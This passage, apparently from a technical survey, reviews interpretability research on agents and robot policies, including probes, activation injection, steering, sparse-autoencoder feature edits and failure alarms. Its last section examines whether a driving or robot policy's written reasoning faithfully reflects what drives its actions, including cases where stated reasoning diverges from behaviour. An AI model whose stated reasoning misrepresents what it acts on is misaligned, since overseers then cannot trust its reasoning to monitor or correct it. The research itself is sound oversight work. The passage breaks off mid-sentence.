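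They don't expect looking inside an agent to reveal its goals. Two systems can pursue the same goal by completely different means, so there may be no common pattern to find. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse searching for cheese might register only that it is searching for something yellow. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

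An engineer can accept much of this and still measure something useful, because she rarely needs a complete and unique description of an agent's goal. She needs to know whether the robot will follow the soup can or the spot when somebody separates them. The choice of rival goals depends on people's interests, but two observers who agree on the test will get the same result whatever their interests. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to treating such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They also recommend watching agents in realistic simulations, and moving the coin is a simple version of that.

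The experiment is also only weak evidence against looking inside an agent. The networks sorted data points and didn't act toward any goal. The classifier also had to find a pattern in the weights that held across separately trained networks. Researchers studying one agent can instead look at its activations while it acts, and it doesn't matter if another agent encodes the same thing differently.

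The point about the yellow cheese is harder to answer. The maze agent that chose the yellow gem had reached yellow lines throughout training, and its activations might have encoded only "yellow". If so, whether the agent was looking for the line depends on what else was yellow in its world, and nobody could learn that from the activations.

### Linear probes and their controls

To train a probe to predict "near the laptop" from a network's activations, an engineer collects many situations, labels each one, records the activations at one layer, and fits the probe to the labels. The network itself doesn't change. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* a score

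*l*<sub>k</sub> = *w*<sub>k</sub> · *g*

where *g* is the list of activations and *w*<sub>k</sub> is a list of learned weights. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest score.

The probe has to do better than guessing on situations it didn't see in training. Accuracy can be misleading if one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose there are five possible answers and one of them is right 90% of the time. A probe that always gives that answer is 90% accurate but has learned nothing. Researchers therefore often use the macro F1 score. They score each answer by combining how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should, and then average the scores. The probe that always gives the common answer gets 0.95 for that answer and 0 for the other four, so its macro F1 is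 0.19.

Even a high score on new situations doesn't show that the agent has learned the concept, because the probe may have learned it instead. Several controls test for this.

One way to check a probe is to shuffle the labels it is trained on. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained agents on small chessboards and probed them for four concepts, such as whether the opponent's queen is under threat. On their scale, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy. With random labels, the probes scored about 0 in every layer, so they weren't simply memorising examples.

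A second control is to probe the network before training. In the larger of the two chess agents, probes could already detect an advantage in pieces when training began. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and to connections that carry the input past some of its layers. An engineer who probed only the trained agent might have concluded that it learned this concept during training.

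Researchers can also give an identical probe the raw observation instead of the activations. If it does equally well, the concept is no easier to recover from the activations than from the observation. They can vary the probe's size too, because a large probe can compute things that the activations don't directly provide.

### Plans in an agent that pushes boxes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement, and its designers gave it no explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance.

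Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned at all, it might do so square by square, and they chose two concepts:

- *Agent Approach Direction*: whether the agent will step onto this square later and, if so, from which direction it will next do so.
- *Box Push Direction*: whether the agent will later push a box off this square and, if so, which way the next box will go.

Each concept has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The labels come from what the agent did in the rest of the episode, so a successful probe has to predict the agent's later behavior from its present activations.

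The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for the square in question and had just 160 weights. They did far better than probes that received the raw board. Probes that also used the neighbouring squares did only slightly better than the smallest ones, so the agent stores what it will do at a square mostly in the numbers for that square.

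When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, these usually formed connected paths for the agent and routes from boxes to targets, though some had an arrow missing. The agent appeared to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. In one case, it planned a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was impossible. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the probes' predictions became more accurate, which suggests the agent used the time to improve its plan.

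Bush and colleagues changed these plans to test whether the agent acts on them. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with random weights of similar size.

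| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random changes also sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases, and this rate varied widely between sets of random weights. The trained probes did much better in every layer, most clearly when they redirected the agent itself. This is strong evidence that the agent uses these two concepts to choose its moves.

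The arrows show where a box will go, but not why the agent is moving it there. In Sokoban, the rules make the purpose obvious. In CoinRun, an arrow pointing to the right-hand end of a training level would fit both possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, so an engineer would still have to move the coin to find out which one the agent is pursuing.

### Maps, plans and a useless key

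Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined observation with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid worlds ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and chose one of four directions.

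The agent's behavior looked fairly goal-directed. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress because keys play that role in games. Langosco and colleagues' chest-opening agent behaved similarly. Keys were scarce during its training, and when they became plentiful, it collected them all before opening the remaining chests.

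But the 75% is based on few moves, because about 97% of the model's moves were optimal. Some wrong moves would lead towards the key by chance. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained at length how to use keys and doors even when the grid had no door. In a further test with two equally short paths, the model collected a useless key from one of them in 67.3% of runs. An indifferent agent would be expected to collect it in about half, so the result supports a real but moderate attraction to the key.

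To look inside the model, the researchers trained a probe to predict what was on a square from the square's coordinates and some of the model's activations. A small neural network probe was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was poor at finding walls.

A linear probe reached only 39.1%, from which Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The result doesn't support that inference, because such a probe would do poorly even if the model encoded the goal's coordinates linearly. The probe adds the contribution of the activations to that of a square's coordinates, so moving one square to the right changes its score for "goal" by the same amount in every grid, whatever the activations contain.

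The decoded maps allow a fairer test of goal-directedness, since an agent that is mistaken about its surroundings can make a wrong move while pursuing the right goal. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. These results partly answer Rajcic and Søgaard's worry about confusing a system's goals with its abilities.

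However, the real grid generally predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. When a move was wrong on the decoded map, it was right on the real grid in 61% to 87% of cases, depending on the grid's size. Many of the errors in the decoded maps therefore probably come from the probe and not from the model's own representation of the grid.

Arghal and colleagues also decoded plans. A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its own earlier predictions to guess how a path would continue. The written reasoning changed what the probes could recover:

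| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of squares | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better with activations from before the reasoning, although it got all five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. The model seems to hold a rough plan at first and then concentrate on the next step. A larger probe wasn't consistently better, which makes it less likely that the probe was solving the maze itself.

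### What a probe for a human concept can't show

A probe can detect only the concepts a researcher chooses to test. Bush and colleagues tested two concepts because they expected a planning agent to need something like them, but the agent may also use concepts that nobody has proposed, and the probes' scores would not show that these were missing.

The examples also have to separate the concept from whatever usually goes with it, for instance by showing the soup can away from its usual spot. A program can label any number of chess positions exactly, but people have to supply the labels for a concept such as "dirty cup", and their disagreements affect what the probe learns.

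When a probe fails to find a concept, the agent may still represent it in another layer or in a form the probe can't detect. Hammersborg and Strümke expected to find that their smaller chess agent represented whether it was in check, because check restricts which moves are legal. The agent learned to play optimally, but the probes found only a weak trace of this information.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe finds. A camera-based network may carry information about the coin simply because the coin is in the image, even if the agent runs past it. Arghal and colleagues tested use directly by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a similar grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. In 456 runs, replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the model's move, even at sites where the probes had worked. Replacing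 them in all layers at once did change it. The model may therefore spread the relevant information over many layers, so that the unchanged layers compensate for a change in one. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, changing one layer was usually enough to make it take the longer route.

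## Testing whether an agent acts on the concepts found inside it

To test whether a robot uses a concept that a probe has found in its activations, researchers change those activations while the robot works and watch how its arm moves. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test on a Sokoban agent. Robot policies are harder to test because they output a stream of motor commands, and an effect may show only after many of them.

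### Three ways to change a policy's activations

Activation injection replaces a policy's activations with those from another episode. Suppose a robot has learned to put a soup can in a basket (task A) and a mug on a plate (task B).

1. The engineers let the robot carry out task A and record the activations of certain layers at every moment.
2. They set up the scene for task B and give the robot the instruction for B.
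3. At every moment of the new episode, they overwrite the live activations of those layers with the recorded ones, and the rest of the network computes the movement.

If the recorded activations represent "get the soup can", the robot should look for a can in the new scene. If they represent a movement to a certain spot, the arm should go to where the can used to be. If the arm flails, the injection may have broken the policy.

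Steering changes less. The engineers look for a direction *v*, a list of numbers that separates, say, fast movements from slow ones, and add it to the activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. If the arm speeds up as α grows, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the policy uses something that *v* captures, though not necessarily speed alone.

The third method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a list *z* of feature values, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations approximately from that list. Engineers switch a feature off by setting its value to zero, or amplify it by multiplying the value. They then add only the resulting change to the original activations:

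*h*′ = *h* + rebuilt(*z*′) − rebuilt(*z*)

For example, suppose the SAE rebuilds the activations (2.1, 2.8) as (2, 3), and the 2 comes entirely from a feature that is active when the gripper is about to close. Switching that feature off changes the rebuilt version to (0, 3), so the engineers subtract 2 from the first of the original activations and get (0.1, 2.8), which keeps the details the SAE failed to capture. If the arm now moves normally but never closes its gripper, the policy needs this feature for closing. If all movement collapses, the engineers learn only that the policy needs the feature for something.

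### Replaying one task in the scene of another

Grant and colleagues tested six policies in over 420,000 episodes, about 7,200 of them in their main injection experiment. Five of the policies are VLAs with 450 million to 7 billion parameters. The sixth, ACT, takes no instructions. The episodes came from four simulated benchmarks, including LIBERO, in which a robot arm handles household objects.

The researchers overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, at all 50 positions of the action chunk. The robot then followed the path of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, although its cameras showed scene B. It completed task B in 2.6%.

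To decide which task the robot was following, they compared its command at each moment with the commands from normal runs of A and B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two commands point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

Δ = similarity to A's command − similarity to B's command

A moment counts for A if Δ is above 0.05 and for B if Δ is below −0.05. Anything in between is a tie, and the headline "override rate" leaves ties out. For example, a command with a similarity of 0.9 to A's and 0.3 to B's counts for A, while one with similarities of 0.62 and 0.60 is a tie.

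| Policy | Episodes | Completed B | Followed A, without ties | Followed A, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Ties make up only 0.3% of the moments for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, so X-VLA's 99.8% describes only the other 40%. For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column also uses the velocity of the hand instead of the command. When measured by the command, X-VLA's figure including ties is 39.5%. GR00T follows task A in more than half of cases by one measure and in almost none by the other, so its result is hard to interpret.

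SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments. Injection into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injection into its vision-language backbone gave 25.6%. Only the first resembles the test on π0.5, so the headline figures overstate the difference between the two policies. Grant and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to SmolVLA's design, in which layers that read from the backbone alternate with layers that process the action. ACT provides no evidence either way, because the injection didn't change its output.

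The override rate is also a coarse measure. In a smaller experiment, the researchers played A's recorded activations back in shuffled order, and π0.5 still counted as following A in 87% of the 54 episodes. Shuffled activations can hardly retrace a path, so a high rate mostly shows that the arm tends to move in A's general direction. Comparing the hand's whole path is a stricter test. Across 338 episodes with π0.5, the path was closer to A's than to B's in 87%, but among the 24 episodes with long tasks, this was true of only 11. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower rate to injection cutting the long episodes short.

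### The block that had moved

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm, a UR10e, after training π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. One task was to put a plush toy in a bowl, and another was to stack a grey block on a blue one. They injected the activations from one task while giving the model the instruction for the other.

| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
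|---|---|---|
| Injection from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight runs that failed, the arm reached for the toy but couldn't grip it.

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had stood during the recording. In all 50 runs, the hand closed at the old position and released there. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on air. When two blocks had changed places, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong colour order.

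Grant and colleagues conclude that the injected activations carry a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to places in the workspace. The reasoning is that if the activations had carried the concept "grey block", the robot could have found the block in the new camera picture. The networks did contain some information about the instruction. In all five VLAs, a probe on the late layers identified which kind of prompt the robot had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy. Recognising the kind of prompt is easier than recovering what it means, but the result still illustrates how a network can carry information about an instruction that the robot's movement doesn't follow.

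### Could overwriting whole layers produce this result?

At least on the real arm, the intervention could simply have replayed the recorded movement. By the last two layers, the network has almost finished computing the movement. Overwriting those layers at every position prevents the new scene from affecting the result. The only other input is the random noise from which flow matching starts. Grant and colleagues report that in simulation, the policy reproduced the recorded command exactly when they also reused the recorded noise. They reused the noise on the real arm too.

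Those 50 runs therefore came close to replaying a recording. Even a robot with a perfect concept of "grey block" would also close its hand on air if engineers recorded its final commands, moved the block and then replayed the commands. Both explanations predict the result with the moved block, so that result isn't evidence for one over the other.

The same robot did reach for the moved block when the researchers gave it the matching instruction without injecting anything. Grant and colleagues infer from this that the coordinates belong to the injected program. The result also shows that this policy wasn't limited to memorised positions, at least for shifts of 10 to 15 cm.

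The controls do rule out a different explanation, that any large disturbance might push the policy back into a familiar movement. With random directions of the same size, π0.5 followed A in 45.5% of 200 simulated episodes, about what we would expect by chance. So the content of the injected activations matters, but that content could be a recorded command rather than a concept.

In another test, the researchers mixed the recorded activations with the live ones:

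| Share of recorded activations | Episodes that followed A | Episodes that completed B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 25% | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 50% | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 75% | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 100% | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

Injecting the activations at half strength was enough to produce the effect, so it doesn't depend on a complete overwrite. But half of a nearly finished command can still pull the arm towards A, so this result doesn't settle what the earlier layers represent. A more informative experiment would inject the activations at a layer where the network has selected its goal but not yet located it in the picture.

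Even if the movement is tied to coordinates, those coordinates could be measured from the robot's base or from other objects in the scene. Shifting all the objects together while the base stays fixed would distinguish the two, but Grant and colleagues say they haven't tried it.

### What happens when only the scene changes

Experiments that don't alter the network provide better evidence that some VLAs rely on remembered positions. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that put a can of alphabet soup in a basket, as its demonstrations showed. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy dropped the soup off the table.

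This brittleness is common. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with displaced objects, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%, depending on the group of tasks. Two older models, OpenVLA and π0, failed every time. Failures can also cluster around particular layouts. In one task, π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one series, but succeeded on 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the two neighbouring series.

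Grant and colleagues also changed the name of the object in π0.5's instruction without changing the scene. Across 220 episodes with 11 names, the hand's final position didn't differ significantly. In these tasks, the name apparently didn't decide where the arm went. A robot that had learned to reach for whatever is at a particular spot would behave the same way.

A fall in success can have other causes, though. Another group, whose work Grant and colleagues cite, saw π0.5 fail on real robots when objects moved and attributed this to changes in the vision encoder during further training. How the robot fails is more informative than how often it fails. An arm that goes straight to the empty spot is probably following a remembered position, while one that hovers over the table may have lost track of the object.

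In the injection tests, π0.5 followed A in all 54 episodes, whether the researchers had trained it on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations. But an almost complete overwrite would produce this result whatever the policy had learned. Grant and colleagues predict that more *varied* training would weaken the effect. More varied training also helped the CoinRun agent.

### How much the instruction matters

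Policies differ widely in how much they depend on the instruction. In one group of LIBERO tasks, where the robot picks up one of several objects, Grant and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time with an empty instruction, while π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time and SmolVLA never did. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

An October 2026 study, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined where in the action expert the instruction has its effect. It covers π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and uses 10,000 moments from 378 recorded demonstrations of ten long tasks. The researchers altered the instructions in five ways:

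- They replaced a word with a synonym.
- They replaced a word with a more general one, such as "apple" with "fruit".
- They reversed a direction, such as "the left plate" to "the right plate".
- They named an object that wasn't in the scene.
- They deleted the instruction.

They then ran the policy with the altered instruction, but restored one layer's activations to what they had been with the original. If this brings the predicted movement closer to the demonstrated one, the layer carries instruction information that affects the movement. Because testing every layer this way is slow, they first estimated the effects from gradients, then measured them exactly for the most promising layers. The estimates were reliable for GR00T but not for π0.5.

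Deleting the instruction strongly changed both models' behavior, and reversing a direction changed it even more. Making the wording more general or naming an absent object had comparatively little effect. The policies therefore use language, but direction words appear to steer the arm more than object names do. If someone asks for soup in a kitchen that has none, the robot might pick up something else.

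In GR00T, reversing directions such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on the robot's movement but barely changed the pattern of similarities among activations, as measured by CKA. An engineer who compared only CKA scores would have concluded that the reversal made little difference to the robot.

The study used recorded moments, so no arm moved in response to the changes. Many of those moments come from the middle of a task, when the picture and joint angles may already reveal what the robot is doing, so the instruction could look less important than it is at the start of the task. The measurements also show only that a movement depends on the words, not that the policy interprets them correctly.

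### Restoring a goal with one direction

The strongest evidence for a usable goal comes from a less prominent experiment by Grant and colleagues. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and tried to restore the goal by editing activations in the vision-language backbone. For each task, they calculated the average difference between the activations with the true instruction and with the filler. In π0.5, they added this difference as a single direction at the instruction's positions in an early layer.

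| What π0.5 received | Episodes in which it completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 |
| Filler and the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler and a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler and another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, although these models needed a separate change for each position in the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate backbone, completed the task in 8 of 30 episodes with the edit and 6 of 30 without it.

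The edit comes so early that the network still has to compute the whole movement from the camera picture, so this can't be a playback. The direction clearly selects a task, but it may do so either by representing the soup can or by triggering a routine that the robot learned for the soup task. The results fit both explanations because the researchers calculated and tested each direction in the same scene. Moving the can before adding the direction would help to distinguish them.

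### Steering speed and height

Some concepts concern how the robot moves instead of what it moves towards. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts without training anything new. One part of each layer adds up thousands of fixed vectors, weighted according to the input. Because these vectors have the same form as the network's final output, they could list the words each vector makes most likely. For example, one vector in the vision-language model that π0 builds on favoured "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

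They picked groups of 10 or 20 vectors whose top words related to speed, and set their weights to a fixed value while the policy ran. They tested OpenVLA in simulation on ten long tasks, with ten runs each. Movements were on average 28% larger with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" groups, but the effect ranged from negligible to large between settings. This comparison can't show whether the "fast" groups sped the arm up or the "slow" groups slowed it down.

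For the real-robot test, Häon and colleagues trained the related model π0-FAST on recordings of the robot carrying toys at different heights and speeds, which the instructions never mentioned. In ten runs of each version, steering with the "low" group produced the lowest paths and steering with the "slow" group produced the slowest movements, while random vectors made little difference. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. But steering with the "high" and "fast" groups gave about the same results as no steering. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast.

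The height test used the arm's real path. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered commands, and the researchers calculated what the steered commands would have been at each moment. The speed test therefore shows that steering with "slow" changes the next command, but not that an arm steered this way would finish its task slowly and safely.

These results suggest that a word the model learned from text can influence a matching property of its movement. They don't show whether the robot distinguishes a soup can from the can's usual spot, since it could move slowly in either case.

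### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot working

Before editing SAE features, researchers need to know that the SAE preserves what the policy uses. They usually check how much of the variance in the activations it reproduces, but a high score can be badly misleading. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5's activations averaged over the 50 positions of the action chunk. These SAEs reproduced over 95% of the variance, but when the researchers wrote the reconstruction back into the running policy, the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. SAEs that treated each position separately kept the success rate at 81.3%.

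The 50 positions stand for successive moments of the movement. Suppose an activation is 1 at the 25 positions before the gripper closes and 0 at the 25 after, so its average is 0.5. An SAE trained on averages can get a perfect reconstruction score by outputting 0.5, but with 0.5 at every position, the policy loses the information about when to close the gripper.

The damage depends on the policy. OpenVLA-OFT collapsed, as π0.5 did, SmolVLA and GR00T hardly changed, and X-VLA did better with averaging (80% success) than without it (51%). It also depends on how the researchers write the result back. If they add only the change made by an edit, as in the formula above, averaging does no harm when there is no edit. In small tests, this method restored most or all of the lost success in OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA. The researchers didn't test it on π0.5.

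Treating each position separately isn't a complete safeguard either. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenVLA in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. In one middle layer, their SAE reproduced 99.9% of the variance, yet success fell from 68% to zero when its reconstruction replaced the original activations. OpenVLA chooses each of seven motor values from 256 intervals, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. In most failed runs the arm almost stopped moving, and because the picture then stopped changing, nothing prompted it to move again. An engineer can detect this by running the robot with the unedited reconstruction before interpreting any feature.

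### Features that respond to events

An SAE may have thousands of features, and a robot can test only a few of them. Jin and colleagues choose candidates from what happens during the task:

1. A program finds the key moments of each run, such as a grasp or a release, from the bends in the hand's path.
2. It groups similar moments by camera picture, position of the hand and progress through the task, and keeps the groups that occur in at least half of a task's runs.
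3. It scores every feature by how sharply its activity spikes, rises or falls at these moments.
4. The researchers switch off the top features one at a time and rerun the tasks.

Switching off the top five features in OpenVLA's last layer lowered success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Switching off features that were merely very active lowered it to about 64%, and switching off random ones had no effect. The timing of a feature's activity is therefore a useful clue to whether the policy depends on it.

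π0.5 behaved differently. In its backbone, switching off a single feature never lowered average success by more than three percentage points. In its action expert, the top features brought success to between 0% and 15%, whichever way the researchers had ranked them, while random features left it at 73% or more. Jin and colleagues see this as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that a feature serves a particular event. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, a feature chosen for one task did nearly the same damage to others. That makes it unlikely that the feature stood for "grasping the bowl".

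Gentler edits were more informative. Multiplying one feature in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task, and another feature made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher in a second task. The robot succeeded in all 50 runs. But the event-based ranking hadn't identified the first feature, which came from the random comparison group. On a real arm told to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing selected features in the last layer left the hand further from the requested colour, but the researchers couldn't reliably choose which colour it approached.

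### Features with tested names

Jin and colleagues use a vision-language model to label the events, but they don't claim to know what each feature means. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard for naming features. It fixes a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true in at least 90% of the moments when the feature is active, and it keeps the name only if this still holds in new episodes. In OpenVLA, names met this standard even on a task that wasn't used to choose them. No individual neurons or random directions qualified for names on that task.

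The researchers then tested 14 feature names that describe OpenVLA's movements by holding the corresponding feature at a high value while the robot ran. For 12 of them, the arm moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. Other features held at the same relative level barely moved it.

In π0.5, the same test moved the arm the wrong way. Keeping the feature named for movement along +x turned up cut the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%, while random features gave 48%. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still correct, because it describes when the feature is active, and that π0.5 encodes its decisions with the sign reversed. This matters for controlling the robot, because a name that predicts a movement perfectly may still be misleading about what happens when someone turns the feature up. The tests also concern only movements, so the only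 evidence for a name such as "bowl grasped" is when the feature is active.

The named features can also serve as an alarm. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the system can report that the robot is about to close its gripper too early. In simulation with π0.5, this alarm caught 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for an alarm based on all the activations. Restricting the alarm to named features therefore did not reduce its accuracy. On a real arm, where operators stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, the main versions of both alarms were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. One variant caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove.

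A language model turns the record of active features into a short explanation. In simulation, it named the right type of failure for 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA runs and about a third of failed π0.5 runs. On the real arm, it was right about 3 of the 8 stove failures the researchers could check. It mainly confused failures to grasp the lid with failures to put the lid on the pot after grasping it, because the features for holding the lid sometimes became active when the hand was empty.

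## Testing whether a robot's stated reasoning explains its actions

Some robot policies write out their reasoning before they move, so people can read it without searching the activations for features. Researchers call this embodied chain-of-thought, after the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering. On the coffee errand, such a policy might write that an open laptop stands between the mug and the person, that a spill would damage it, and that the arm should go around the front, and then produce the motor commands.

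*Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which the policy rephrases the task, makes a plan, picks the current subtask, names a movement, lists the visible objects, and only then outputs an action. The policy repeats this sequence at every step.

Stated reasoning looks like the simplest way to give people readable goals. A line such as "now I need to pick up the soup" states the current goal in ordinary words, and it appears before the arm moves, so someone could still intervene. It also seems to provide an explanation in symbols people already understand, which an instruction-following VLA otherwise lacks.

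Whether it does so depends on how the text affects the movement. If *o* is the observation, *z* the written reasoning and *a* the action, the policy works in two stages:

π(*z*, *a* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) · π(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The second stage receives the camera images as well as the text, so it can ignore the text. A policy could write "fetch the soup can" and then reach for the spot where the can usually sits.

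### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a policy's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. For example, learning to describe scenes might improve how a network processes images even if the robot's movements never depend on the descriptions.

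Foutter and colleagues first examined whether better driving goes with better reasoning in Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write their reasoning and then output a path for the next few seconds. They compared a version trained on annotated demonstrations with a later version also trained with reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed in substance and whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The researchers also measured how far each predicted path was from an expert's.

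Reinforcement learning reduced the sideways error most reliably when it had also improved the reasoning, but it often improved the path when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link between the two inconclusive. That seems right, because a model that writes "turn left" before and after the extra training may have learned to turn left more accurately, and its reasoning could be faithful both times.

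### Five checks on a driving model

To define faithfulness more precisely, Foutter and colleagues imagine changing the text. They divide it into a scene description *z*<sub>1</sub>, a justification *z*<sub>2</sub> and a manoeuvre *z*<sub>3</sub>, such as "keep lane" or "turn right". Suppose somebody overwrites step *k* with *z*′. The reasoning is faithful if

*P*(*a* | *z*<sub>k</sub> set to *z*′, *o*, earlier steps) = average of *P*(*a* | *z*<sub>3</sub>)

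where the average covers the manoeuvres that the policy would write after *z*′. If somebody replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the camera still shows the scene that led to "keep lane".

Taken literally, the formula is too strict for a real car. The words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is, so a policy has to use the camera to steer round the corner, which the formula doesn't allow. A more practical requirement would be that changing the text changes the part of the action it describes.

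Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a training objective. They instead check the finished reasoning and path for consistency:

1. The scene description matches the camera picture.
2. The justification follows from the scene description.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path fits the justification.

The fifth check can catch cases that the fourth misses. Suppose the justification is to give a cyclist plenty of room and the manoeuvre is "keep lane". A path that stays in the lane but runs very close to the cyclist passes the fourth check but fails the fifth.

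A policy can pass all five without acting on its reasoning. For example, a policy driving a car towards a crossing might write that someone is crossing, that it must give way and that it will stop, and then plan a path that stops before the crossing. But if another car had nearly always stopped in the next lane when someone was crossing in the training recordings, the part of the network that produces the path could have learned to brake for that car instead. When a pedestrian is crossing and the next lane is empty, the policy would then write the same reasoning but fail to stop.

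The last two checks would fail that morning, but they gave no warning beforehand. An intervention could have given one. Engineers could edit the other car out of a recorded picture, or keep the picture and change the text to "the crossing is clear, carry on", then see whether the path still stopped.

Foutter and colleagues also argue that a faithful policy always passes the checks. Their proof assumes that each step of faithful reasoning makes sense given the one before. Without that assumption, a car could mistake the pedestrian for a post, write "the road is clear" and drive on for that reason. Its account of its action would be faithful, but the car would fail the first check. A failed check therefore shows that something is wrong, but not always that the reasoning is unfaithful.

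### Rewarding a policy for consistency

Foutter and colleagues needed an automatic judge to use the checks in training, so they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples. They compared its labels with those of four people on 100 samples, and it matched the majority label in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict Gemini's labels. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent examples, was 87%.

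During reinforcement learning, the driving model earned a reward for an accurate path and for each check that Pinocchio expected it to pass:

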